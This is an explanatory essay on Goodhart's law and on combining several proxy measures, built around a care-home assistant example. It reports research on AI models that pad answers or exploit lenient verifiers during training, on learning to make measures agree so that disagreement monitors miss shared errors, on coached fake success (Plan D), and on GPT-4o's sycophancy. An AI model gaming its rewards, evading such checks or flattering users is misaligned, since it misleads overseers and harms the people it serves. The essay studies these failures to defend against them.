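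A quantilizer can also use a combination of measures. If it ranks plans by their lowest score instead of by mood, sedation falls near the bottom and the quantilizer never picks it. The remaining danger is plans that all three measures overrate. If the staff would propose such a plan once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 1,000, however much the measures overrate it. An assistant that maximized the lowest score would choose the plan whenever its search found it and no other available plan had a higher lowest score. Limiting the search therefore gives some protection against errors that all the measures share, which no way of combining the scores can provide.

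The guarantee covers one decision at a time. Suppose a day in bed does a resident no harm but a month does, and the staff suggest bed on one day in 100. If they choose each day independently, they will suggest two days in a row about once in 10,000 times. An assistant that quantilizes each day separately with q = 0.01 could choose bed every day. Quantilizing whole monthly schedules would restore the factor of 100, but the designer would need realistic schedules to sample from. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

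MIRI also considers the objection to satisficing that a satisficer might build a maximizer. An assistant that needs a mood score of at least 5 could hand the planning to a program that maximizes mood, since that would be an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer has less reason to do this, because the trusted distribution limits how likely it is to delegate to a maximizer. If the staff would do it once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000. This reply is weaker in a home where the staff already leave the timetable to optimizing software. Because quantilizers still rely on a utility function, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* proposes the more radical alternative of giving it up altogether.

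Quantilizers are still largely theoretical. The reference page *Quantilization* calls them more a tool for exploring ways around Goodhart's law than a practical design. In a newsletter discussion, researchers at Forethought say that how to train one is an open problem. They favour giving an AI values with diminishing returns, which it can still maximize in the ordinary way.

### Diminishing returns and moderate mixes

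Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know something about their values that the objective leaves out. He imagines a robot that earns reward for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. It can't find out which square is correct but assigns the left a slightly higher probability, so it goes left and stays there forever. If both possible rewards are linear, this is the best policy, even though it looks like a Goodhart failure, because moving back and forth only wastes turns. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square would also have agreed to the policy before learning which square was more likely.

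With even slightly diminishing returns, the best policy keeps returning to both squares. A similar calculation applies to a care home that divides ten hours between friendship and fun, with credence p that only friendship matters and 1 − p that only fun does. If x hours of whichever one matters are worth xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the best division satisfies

$$\frac{x}{10-x}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-a)},$$

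where x is the time for friendship. With p = 0.6 and linear returns (a = 1), friendship gets all ten hours. With square roots (a = 0.5), it gets 6.9 hours and fun gets 3.1. With a = 0.9, fun gets only about ten minutes. A moderate mix thus requires returns that diminish fairly quickly. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* points out that the exact rate may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could bring back milder versions of the same problem.

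Armstrong also says the designer should weight all the candidate objectives by probability instead of maximizing the most likely one, and should put them on comparable scales so that the AI doesn't focus on whichever is easiest to raise. The designer must also include the true objective among the candidates and not assign it an unfairly low probability. Armstrong thinks this last condition is the hardest to guarantee, because simple proxies tend to seem more probable than a complicated true objective.

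The care-home scores show why this condition matters. If the assistant adds the square roots of the three scores, A gets 7.35, B 7.22 and C 6.31, so it chooses A, ordinary care. But the version of B in which residents choose their own programmes gets 7.40, so the assistant would choose that instead. The square root makes each extra point of mood count for less, but B's mood score is still seven points too high.

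## Disagreement between measures as a warning

Averages, minimums and thresholds don't directly measure how far apart a plan's scores are, but a wide gap can itself be a warning. Suppose the care-home assistant calculates each plan's spread, its highest score minus its lowest. Ordinary good care (A) scores 6 on every measure, so its spread is 0. Sedating entertainment (B) and the strict improvement programme (C) each have a highest score of 10 and a lowest of 2, so their spreads are 8. If the assistant flags any spread above 4, it will flag both bad plans and pass the good one.

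### Penalties, triggers and audits

A designer can use disagreement between measures as a penalty, a trigger or an audit. With a penalty, the assistant maximizes an objective such as the average score minus some multiple of the spread between the scores. With a trigger, the assistant stops when the spread passes a limit, and either falls back on ordinary care or asks a person. With an audit, the designer keeps one measure out of planning and training, and later compares it with the measures the assistant used.

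All three methods work in the example. B's average is 6.33 and A's is 6, so a penalty of 5 percent of the spread lowers B to 5.93 and A wins. A trigger blocks B and C if its limit is 4. If the assistant plans with only mood and requests, it chooses B, and an audit with the goods index then shows that B scores 2.

The penalty, the trigger and the audit differ in what the assistant gains by making its measures agree. Under a penalty, agreement directly raises its score. Under a trigger, agreement helps if training rewards the assistant for getting plans approved. Under an audit, the assistant gains nothing from agreement as long as the results don't influence its training.

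### What scores alone cannot reveal

The spread is 0 whether all the measures are right or all are wrong by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab make this precise by splitting each measure's error into a shared part and an individual part. Let q be a plan's true welfare, c the error that all the measures share, and uⱼ the individual error of measure j. Its score is then

$$s_j=q+c+u_j,$$

and the difference between two scores is

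$$s_j-s_k=u_j-u_k.$$

The shared error cancels, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors.

A designer might hope to find c in some other statistic, such as the average score or the correlations between measures across many plans. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any quantity h that varies from plan to plan and averages zero. Add h to each plan's true welfare and subtract it from the shared error:

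$$s_j=(q+h)+(c-h)+u_j.$$

If Plan D scores 8 on all three measures, its true welfare may be 8, or it may be 3 with every measure 5 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is every statistic calculated from them.

Low disagreement can even accompany a higher risk. In the earlier example of three proxies whose errors each have a variance of 1, the scores' expected average squared distance from their mean is 0.67 if the errors are independent, but only 0.27 if they have a correlation of 0.6. Averaging cancels less of the error when errors are correlated, so a designer who preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the less accurate one.

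Monitoring the training process doesn't remove this limit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study models that earn reward when an automatic checker accepts their answers. They imagine a monitor that can see the whole training record, including the answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's parameters. Because the verdicts are the only feedback, the record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so the monitor would raise the alarm equally often in both cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it also covers a checker that accepts an answer only if it passes on several measures.

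### Checking against an outside anchor

Something outside the panel has to supply the missing information. Afrin and Shihab call this an anchor, a separate estimate of true quality. In the care home, it might be an assessment by a visiting doctor. But the anchor also has an error, η, and subtracting the anchor from a measure's score gives

$$s_j-(q+\eta)=c+u_j-\eta.$$

The doctor's error η appears in every measure's apparent error, so it looks exactly like an error the measures share. If the doctor's assessments had an error variance of 0.4, the average of three independent proxies would appear to have an error variance of 0.73 instead of 0.33. The designer would wrongly conclude that the proxies' errors were correlated.

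A second anchor solves this problem if the two anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the measures' errors. The designer calculates the panel's error relative to each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results. The anchors' errors then drop out, leaving the variance of the panel's own error.

This independence is hard to achieve. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and an AI judge. They found that rankings by two AI judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where answers that one judge ranked higher tended to be ranked slightly lower by the other. Questions about welfare are more like the open-ended ones. Anchors can also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab could not establish a useful limit on a panel's error from 80 pairs of mathematics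 answers, and they estimate that doing so would take about 100,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues show how well audits can work when they reveal the truth exactly. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each question included a hint with a correct ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of accepted answers during training and used the results to make the errors they found less likely. This raised accuracy to 95.2 percent, close to the 97.2 percent from auditing every accepted answer. A care home has no audit that reveals a resident's true welfare, so it can't expect results this good.

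### Rising disagreement during training

An imperfect outside panel can still detect a great deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions. An AI verifier checked each answer against a rubric, and the model earned reward for the criteria the verifier credited. Some training runs used a weak verifier and others used a strong one. A panel of three more capable judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical verdicts and 76 percent of science verdicts, while the strong verifier agreed with it on 92 percent of both.

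Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The verifier's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in medicine. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

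A separate test supported the panel's warning. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes. They credited answers that met only part of a requirement, that implied something without stating it, or that made a related point instead of the required one. Each kind accounted for about a third of the 53,447 rejected credits. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Comparing two such verifiers may therefore miss some of the errors that a model learns to exploit.

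The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The three judges scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier about 75. The panel matched the experts no better than the strong verifier did, so some of the credits it rejected may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel and the verifiers may share errors.

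### The same judges without the rubric

A panel that applies the rubric can catch a verifier's mistakes, but it can't notice what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore asked the same three judges to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained using the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

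| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded accuracy or leaving out unwanted material. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5 percent of the rubrics' weight is for accuracy and leaving out unwanted material, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the rubrics and retraining.

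How strongly the judges preferred the original model also depends on their instructions. The researchers told the judges working without the rubric to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. Vaguer instructions might have produced a weaker preference. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of subject and verifier.

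The same judges made both comparisons, so the reversal came from the question they had to answer. A fourth judge using the same rubric would probably not have revealed the problem. Similarly, in a care home, asking another nurse to fill in the goods index may be less useful than asking a nurse who has not seen the index how a resident is doing.

### A warning without an outside judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for developers who can't afford an outside panel. It compares how the model answers with and without the rubric in front of it. First, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and collect ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable each answer is for the same model with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average, over all the answers, of

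$$\frac{\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, rubric})}{\text{length of answer in tokens}},$$

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to answer ordinary questions the way it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of training in every run, so it gave no such warning.

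This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a monitor that works whatever the truth about the answers. The gap relies on the model writing good answers when it can see the rubric. By the panel's standard, it did so here. In medicine with the weak verifier, answers written with the rubric earned between 75 and 83 percent of the available credit from the panel, while answers written without it never earned more than 38 percent.

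But the gap only measures how well a model has learned the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until near the end of training, so it would not have warned a developer that judges without the rubric preferred the original model's medical answers.

### High-stakes tests and an outside check

American schools provide a human precedent. Many states reward or penalize schools and teachers based on their students' scores on a state test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students, has no such consequences for teachers. If students are really learning more, their scores should rise on both tests.

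Texas students had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations from 1994 to 1998, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. The gap between black and white students shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. Some of the improvement was real, since fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose more in Texas than nationally, but the gains in mathematics were also larger on the state test than on NAEP.

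Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, in mathematics and science, to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on the state's mathematics and reading tests correlated at 0.85. The other three tests correlated with one another at between 0.71 and 0.88, but their correlations with the state tests were between −0.07 and 0.21. An official who checked only whether the two state tests agreed would have seen nothing wrong. Klein and colleagues are cautious about this result because the schools were not a representative sample.

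The same pattern has appeared outside Texas. Ho and Polikoff (2025) report in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that eighth-grade mathematics scores on New York's state test rose by more than half a standard deviation from 2005 to 2009, while the state's NAEP scores rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Across 26 states, gains on state tests from 2003 to 2005 were about four times the gains on NAEP.

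Ho and Polikoff explain these differences using the work of the education researcher Daniel Koretz. A test can cover only a sample of what students should know. If the sample is similar every year, teachers can spend more time on topics that usually appear and less on the rest, and can coach students in tricks that work only for that style of question. Kentucky teachers reported something similar in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), crediting their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

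Disagreement with NAEP does not prove that a state's gains are false. Klein and colleagues quote Robert Linn's warning that "Divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right". The trends may diverge because students start trying harder on the state test or because weaker students stop taking it. Teachers may also cover the state's curriculum better, a real improvement that NAEP might miss.

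NAEP's design made it hard to game. In the period Klein and colleagues studied, each student answered only a sample of the questions, and the test produced no scores for individual students or schools, so a school had little to gain from preparing for it. A care home could copy this by having outsiders assess a random sample of residents, using varied questions, and reporting only an overall result.

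### False alarms

Measures can disagree about a good plan for harmless reasons, such as raters using the scale differently. A nurse who marks every plan three points low widens the spread of scores without changing which plan has the highest average. Comparing changes over time, as the school studies do, easily fixes this because a constant difference cancels. Individual errors can also trigger the warning, even though they largely cancel in the average.

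A deeper problem arises when the measures stand for different theories of well-being. If qⱼ is the plan's welfare according to theory j, the difference between two scores is

$$s_j-s_k=(q_j-q_k)+(u_j-u_k).$$

The first bracket would remain even if every measure were perfect. Freud's refusal of painkillers would score low for mood and high for requests, because hedonism and desire theories conflict in his case. Ajay's nightly drink would score high for mood and low for goods. Flagging every spread above 4 would catch both cases, even with accurate measures.

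An assistant that avoided every plan on which the measures disagree would favour bland plans. It would accept an afternoon that scores 5 on every measure and flag one spent practising a difficult piece of music, which might score 5 for mood, 9 for requests and 10 for goods. Disagreement is better evidence of error when the measures are meant to track the same thing, such as a resident's mood, because then at least one of them must be wrong.

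The share of alarms that are false also depends on which plans the assistant checks. Suppose the limit flags 90 percent of plans that exploit a measure and 10 percent of honest plans. If one plan in 100 is exploitative, the alarm flags 9 exploitative plans and 99 honest ones in every 1,000, so about 8 percent of alarms are correct. But a long search favours exploitative plans. If half of the plans the assistant proposes are exploitative, 90 percent of alarms are correct. So it is better to apply the alarm to the plans the assistant wants to carry out than to every plan it considers.

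### Who answers the alarm

Someone has to decide what to do about a flagged plan. If the measures may disagree because of a faulty wristband, a nurse can check it. If they disagree because the theories conflict, more measurement won't help, and the decision is about whose view of a good life should prevail. The resident has a strong claim to decide in a case like Freud's, but she is a less reliable judge of Plan B if the home has already sedated her.

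The person the assistant consults may also share the measures' mistakes. A nurse who mistakes quietness for contentment will approve sedation when the assistant asks her. If it asks dozens of times a day, she may approve plans without looking at them closely. A safe default, in which the assistant provides ordinary care until somebody has investigated, reduces the pressure on her.

Reviewing only flagged plans misses errors that all the measures share, because the measures agree on those plans. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which collecting human feedback on cases where reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing cases at random. The care home should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged plans. If all the measures overrate one in 100 of these, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, though the reviewer must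 still be able to recognize the error.

### Training a system to make its measures agree

A disagreement penalty works differently once the assistant can learn from it. Suppose the assistant maximizes the average score minus λ times the spread. In terms of welfare and errors, its objective is

$$q+c+\bar u-\lambda\,(\text{spread}),$$

where ū is the average individual error. If the measures track the same thing, the spread depends only on the individual errors. A point of shared error therefore raises the objective exactly as much as a point of true welfare and adds nothing to the penalty. The assistant has an incentive to replace errors that disagreement can reveal with errors that it can't.

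The care home example shows how this could happen. A beats the original Plan B if λ is above about 0.04, but it beats the version of B with documentaries, which scores 5 for goods, only if λ is above 0.27. Suppose the assistant next finds programmes that raise both of the lower scores to 8. The average is then 8.67 and the spread only 2, so A wins only if λ is above 1.33. This plan would also pass the trigger, although the residents are as sedated as before.

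The designer can't keep increasing λ. Raising the highest of three scores by one point adds a third of a point to the average and λ points to the penalty, so if λ is above one third, the assistant gains by holding the highest score down. With λ at 0.5, for example, adding a concert that raises A's mood score from 6 to 10 and changes no other score would lower the plan's result from 6 to 5.33, so the assistant would leave the concert out.

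Afrin and Shihab found that a disagreement penalty did about as well as a plain mean, but their comparison did not test this danger, because the rules only selected from 32 finished answers. The model that Rentschler and Roberts trained is a closer example, because it learned formulaic arguments that most of its evaluators accepted, even without an explicit reward for agreement.

A trigger creates a similar incentive if training rewards the assistant for plans that go ahead. The designer can weaken this incentive by giving a flagged plan the same reward whether or not the reviewer approves it, but the assistant may still gain by avoiding flags if unflagged plans earn more.

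An audit avoids the incentive only while its results stay out of the assistant's training. Moya and colleagues deliberately trained on audit results, which worked because their audits were always right. With a fallible audit, the assistant could learn to exploit the audit's errors too. The designer can cause a similar problem without training on the audit. If she builds 20 versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the best audit result, she has done best-of-20 sampling on the measure she was holding back.

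Ho and Polikoff describe a proposal by Neal that would separate these roles in schools. One test would stay much the same every year to measure progress, and nobody's pay or job would depend on it. A second test would determine teachers' and schools' ratings, and its content and format would change too much each year for coaching to work. In the care home, the designer could keep one assessment fixed and never use it to choose plans or versions of the assistant. The designer could then vary the questions used to produce the scores that the assistant tries to raise.

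## Whether combining measures removes the failure or moves it

Combining measures can rule out a plan that exploits one of them, but a longer search may turn up another plan that exploits them all. According to the relocation argument, this is unavoidable, and combining measures only changes where the failure occurs. The argument has three premises:

1. Whatever rule combines the measures, an optimizer ends up with one score or one decision for each plan.
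2. That score is still a proxy, and it overrates some plans.
3. Optimization favours overrated plans, so a strong enough search will choose one.

A combined measure of welfare is still a proxy, but a search that uses it may not always end with an overrated plan. The search ends with an overrated plan only if it can reach one and that plan scores higher than every good plan.

### Rarer and costlier errors

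Combining measures can make such plans much rarer. In the earlier example with independent errors, a single proxy overrated one plan in 100 by more than 10, while the minimum of three proxies did so for only one in a million. The minimum can still fail, but this will almost never happen to an assistant that considers only a few hundred plans.

An overrated plan may also require too many resources. If forging certificates takes more staff time than teaching the classes, an assistant with limited staff has a reason to teach the classes.

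These replies are weaker against a system that learns from its scores. Such a system can start with a plan that scores slightly too high on one measure and keep whatever changes raise the score, so it doesn't have to find a plan that scores too high on all three by luck.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied which errors in a checker a model learns to exploit during training. A language model had to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action by citing the features of the case that mattered. A program could work out which features mattered in each of 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. They then trained the model with checkers that each had a known flaw.

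One checker gave credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations. Its score from the checker ended at 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another checker could not distinguish certain related features but still ranked nearly all explanations correctly. True reward under this checker rose to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 under an exact checker.

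Arunkumar and colleagues could predict this difference before training by testing how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The first checker did so in 21 percent of pairs and the second in 3 percent. The first also did harm in all ten replication runs, although the amount varied. These results suggest that training exploits errors in which the checker overrates something the system can learn to do, and that errors that don't change the ranking are mostly harmless. Combining measures therefore helps if it removes the first kind of error, even if many others remain.

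### Goods that nobody measures

A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* supports the relocation argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that when resources are limited, maximizing a proxy drives the attributes it ignores to their lowest possible levels, as happened to beauty in Neth's example.

To prove this, suppose an ignored attribute were still above its minimum. The AI could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and use them to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy's score, so the AI had not yet maximized it.

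This covers any continuous proxy that rises whenever one of its attributes rises, such as a weighted sum. A minimum doesn't always rise when one attribute does, but the same argument works if the AI spreads the freed resources over all the measured attributes, since this raises the lowest one too. The argument does not apply to an assistant that accepts any plan above a set of floors. Once a plan meets the floors, the assistant has no reason to take more from unmeasured goods, although it has no reason to protect them either.

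In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four levels, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The table is based on the assumption that no level can fall below zero and on an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being.

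| What the system maximizes | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting point) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement quality and diversity | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Total value rises with every attribute the designers add, and with three attributes it ends slightly above its starting point. In this sense, combining measures reduces the damage. But well-being stays at zero until they include it, so a person who cares mainly about well-being gains nothing from the other additions.

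Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, given two more assumptions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level of value. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects that these assumptions rule out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and that real attributes may have lower limits that prevent the worst losses.

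Neth proposes a more plausible condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some ignored good is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. A care home would meet this condition if its residents had some companionship, nobody measured it, and no improvement in anything else could make up for their having none.

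Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the problem grows as AI systems gain new abilities. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 100 tools has 4,950. The share of quality that anyone measures tends towards zero if a fixed share of these interactions matter, each of those needs its own measure, and the budget for measures grows more slowly than the number of pairs. However, their model treats each aspect of quality as either measured or not. A doctor's overall judgement of a resident can reflect many interactions at once, so coverage need not shrink this quickly.

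### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

A proxy that includes every good can also fail, for example if its weights are slightly wrong. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy's score can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

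In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding the robot for the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, so in this case adding a second measure solves the problem completely.

But this works only if the robot must decide for certain which rooms to clean. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The coin toss scores 0.5 on average on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The coin toss therefore ranks higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable again.

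Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. In their framework, a policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues picture the proxy and the true reward as two arrows. Unless the arrows point the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. If the system can make small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. This holds even among policies that score close to the proxy's maximum.

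Combining measures does not avoid the theorem, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, and so is the minimum or product of each action's scores.

When a system chooses from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. Skalse and colleagues construct one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their statement of this result by adding that the policies must differ in more than one direction. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally. The construction starts from the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy does not have.

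Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable even if it misranks only policies that training would never reach. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue this. Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. On this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if maximizing it gives a worse result than some reference policy. This is closer to what a care home needs to know, which is whether an assistant that maximizes the proxy would do worse than the current staff.

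*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present with a proxy that contains very little of that information. Adding welfare measures adds information, so it can help a limited assistant a great deal and still leave the same objective unsafe for a much more capable one.

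### When combining causes the failure

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining measures can cause a failure even when each measure is sound. This goes further than the relocation argument, which could be true even if combining measures did no harm. The researchers gave language models one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Short answers are easier to write than correct ones, so the models learned to give brief guesses.

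Their theorem explains why. Suppose a system can use an easy approach that always earns the easy reward, or a hard approach that earns the hard reward with probability ρ. Each approach also has a probability η of earning both. If the rule for combining the rewards, f, treats them equally, the easy approach has an expected advantage of

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big),$$

where f(1,0) is the combined reward for one success and f(0,0) is the reward for none. This is positive if ρ and η are below 1 and one success earns more than none. In an idealized version of a common training method, the system then ends up using the easy approach wherever it starts. A strict minimum or product escapes the theorem, because it gives nothing for a single success.

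Li and colleagues address this by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. Given four attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58 percent of problems, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards. Its answers were still 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Giving brevity less weight in the sum only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

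In a care home, television may raise reported mood every afternoon, while friendships take months to develop and sometimes never do. A designer could reward mood only when the goods index is satisfactory, but she would first have to decide that goods take priority, which a hedonist would reject.

### Plan D

Suppose a longer search for plans in the care home example turns up Plan D, in which the assistant coaches residents to report joy, ask for trivial certified courses and pass them. The plan scores 9 on all three measures, although the residents' true welfare under it is 1.

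| Plan | Mood | Requests | Goods | Sum | Product | Minimum | Spread | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary good care | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: sedating entertainment | 10 | 7 | 2 | 19 | 140 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| C: strict improvement programme | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| D: coached success | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 729 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that maximizes the sum, the product or the minimum chooses D. The plan passes every set of floors up to 9, and its spread is zero, so a disagreement check does not flag it. An assistant that maximized mood alone would have chosen B from these four plans, which is better for the residents, so adding the other measures led to a worse plan.

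The right response depends on where the failure has moved. It may have moved to goods that nobody measures. For example, the courses might leave no time for family visits. The designer can then add a measure of family contact, and D will score badly on it.

The failure may instead come from the residents' reports. The mood score depends on what residents say about their feelings, and the requests score on what they ask for, so the assistant can raise both by coaching residents in what to say. Panels of AI judges also share errors, but here the assistant creates the error. Another questionnaire would probably have the same flaw. The designer needs evidence that does not depend on what residents say, such as whether they eat well or seek each other out when nobody has organized anything. For the goods score, she needs to check what the courses teach instead of counting certificates.

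A third possibility is that the coaching has changed what residents want. If they now sincerely want the courses, the requests score is accurate, and more honest reporting would not lower it. Philosophers call preferences that people adjust to their circumstances adaptive preferences. Aesop's fox forms one when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A simple desire theory implies that the residents benefit from getting courses they have learned to want, as it does for Parfit's addict. A joint necessity theorist can deny this, because the courses are not worth wanting. But separate measures of enjoyment and goods would not show her whether the residents benefit, since their enjoyment may have nothing to do with what they learn.

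The home can't ignore every preference that has changed. A resident who can no longer walk far may come to love watching birds from her window, and she seems better off for it. The designer could pause the coaching, offer attractive alternatives and see whether residents still ask for courses. She could also compare their requests with what they wanted when they arrived. Neither test is conclusive, because a habit can outlast the coaching that created it, and people can have good reasons to change their minds.

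A failure can also move to the weights or thresholds, when some measure reflects the problem but the rule gives that measure too little influence. For example, the version of B with documentaries passes if every floor is 5 but fails if every floor is 6. By contrast, no choice of weights or floors accepts A and rejects D. Changing the rule can keep out a bad plan and still accept a good one only if at least one measure scores the bad plan lower.

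### Flattery in GPT-4o

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, showed how adding one measure can weaken another. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

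OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The failure was in how the signals were weighted, since the one that limited sycophancy was still present but had less influence.

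OpenAI's checks before release had a related problem. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the model. Like the thumbs-up ratings, this trial relied on users' reactions, so it was probably biased towards agreeable answers too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, which the company later called the wrong decision.

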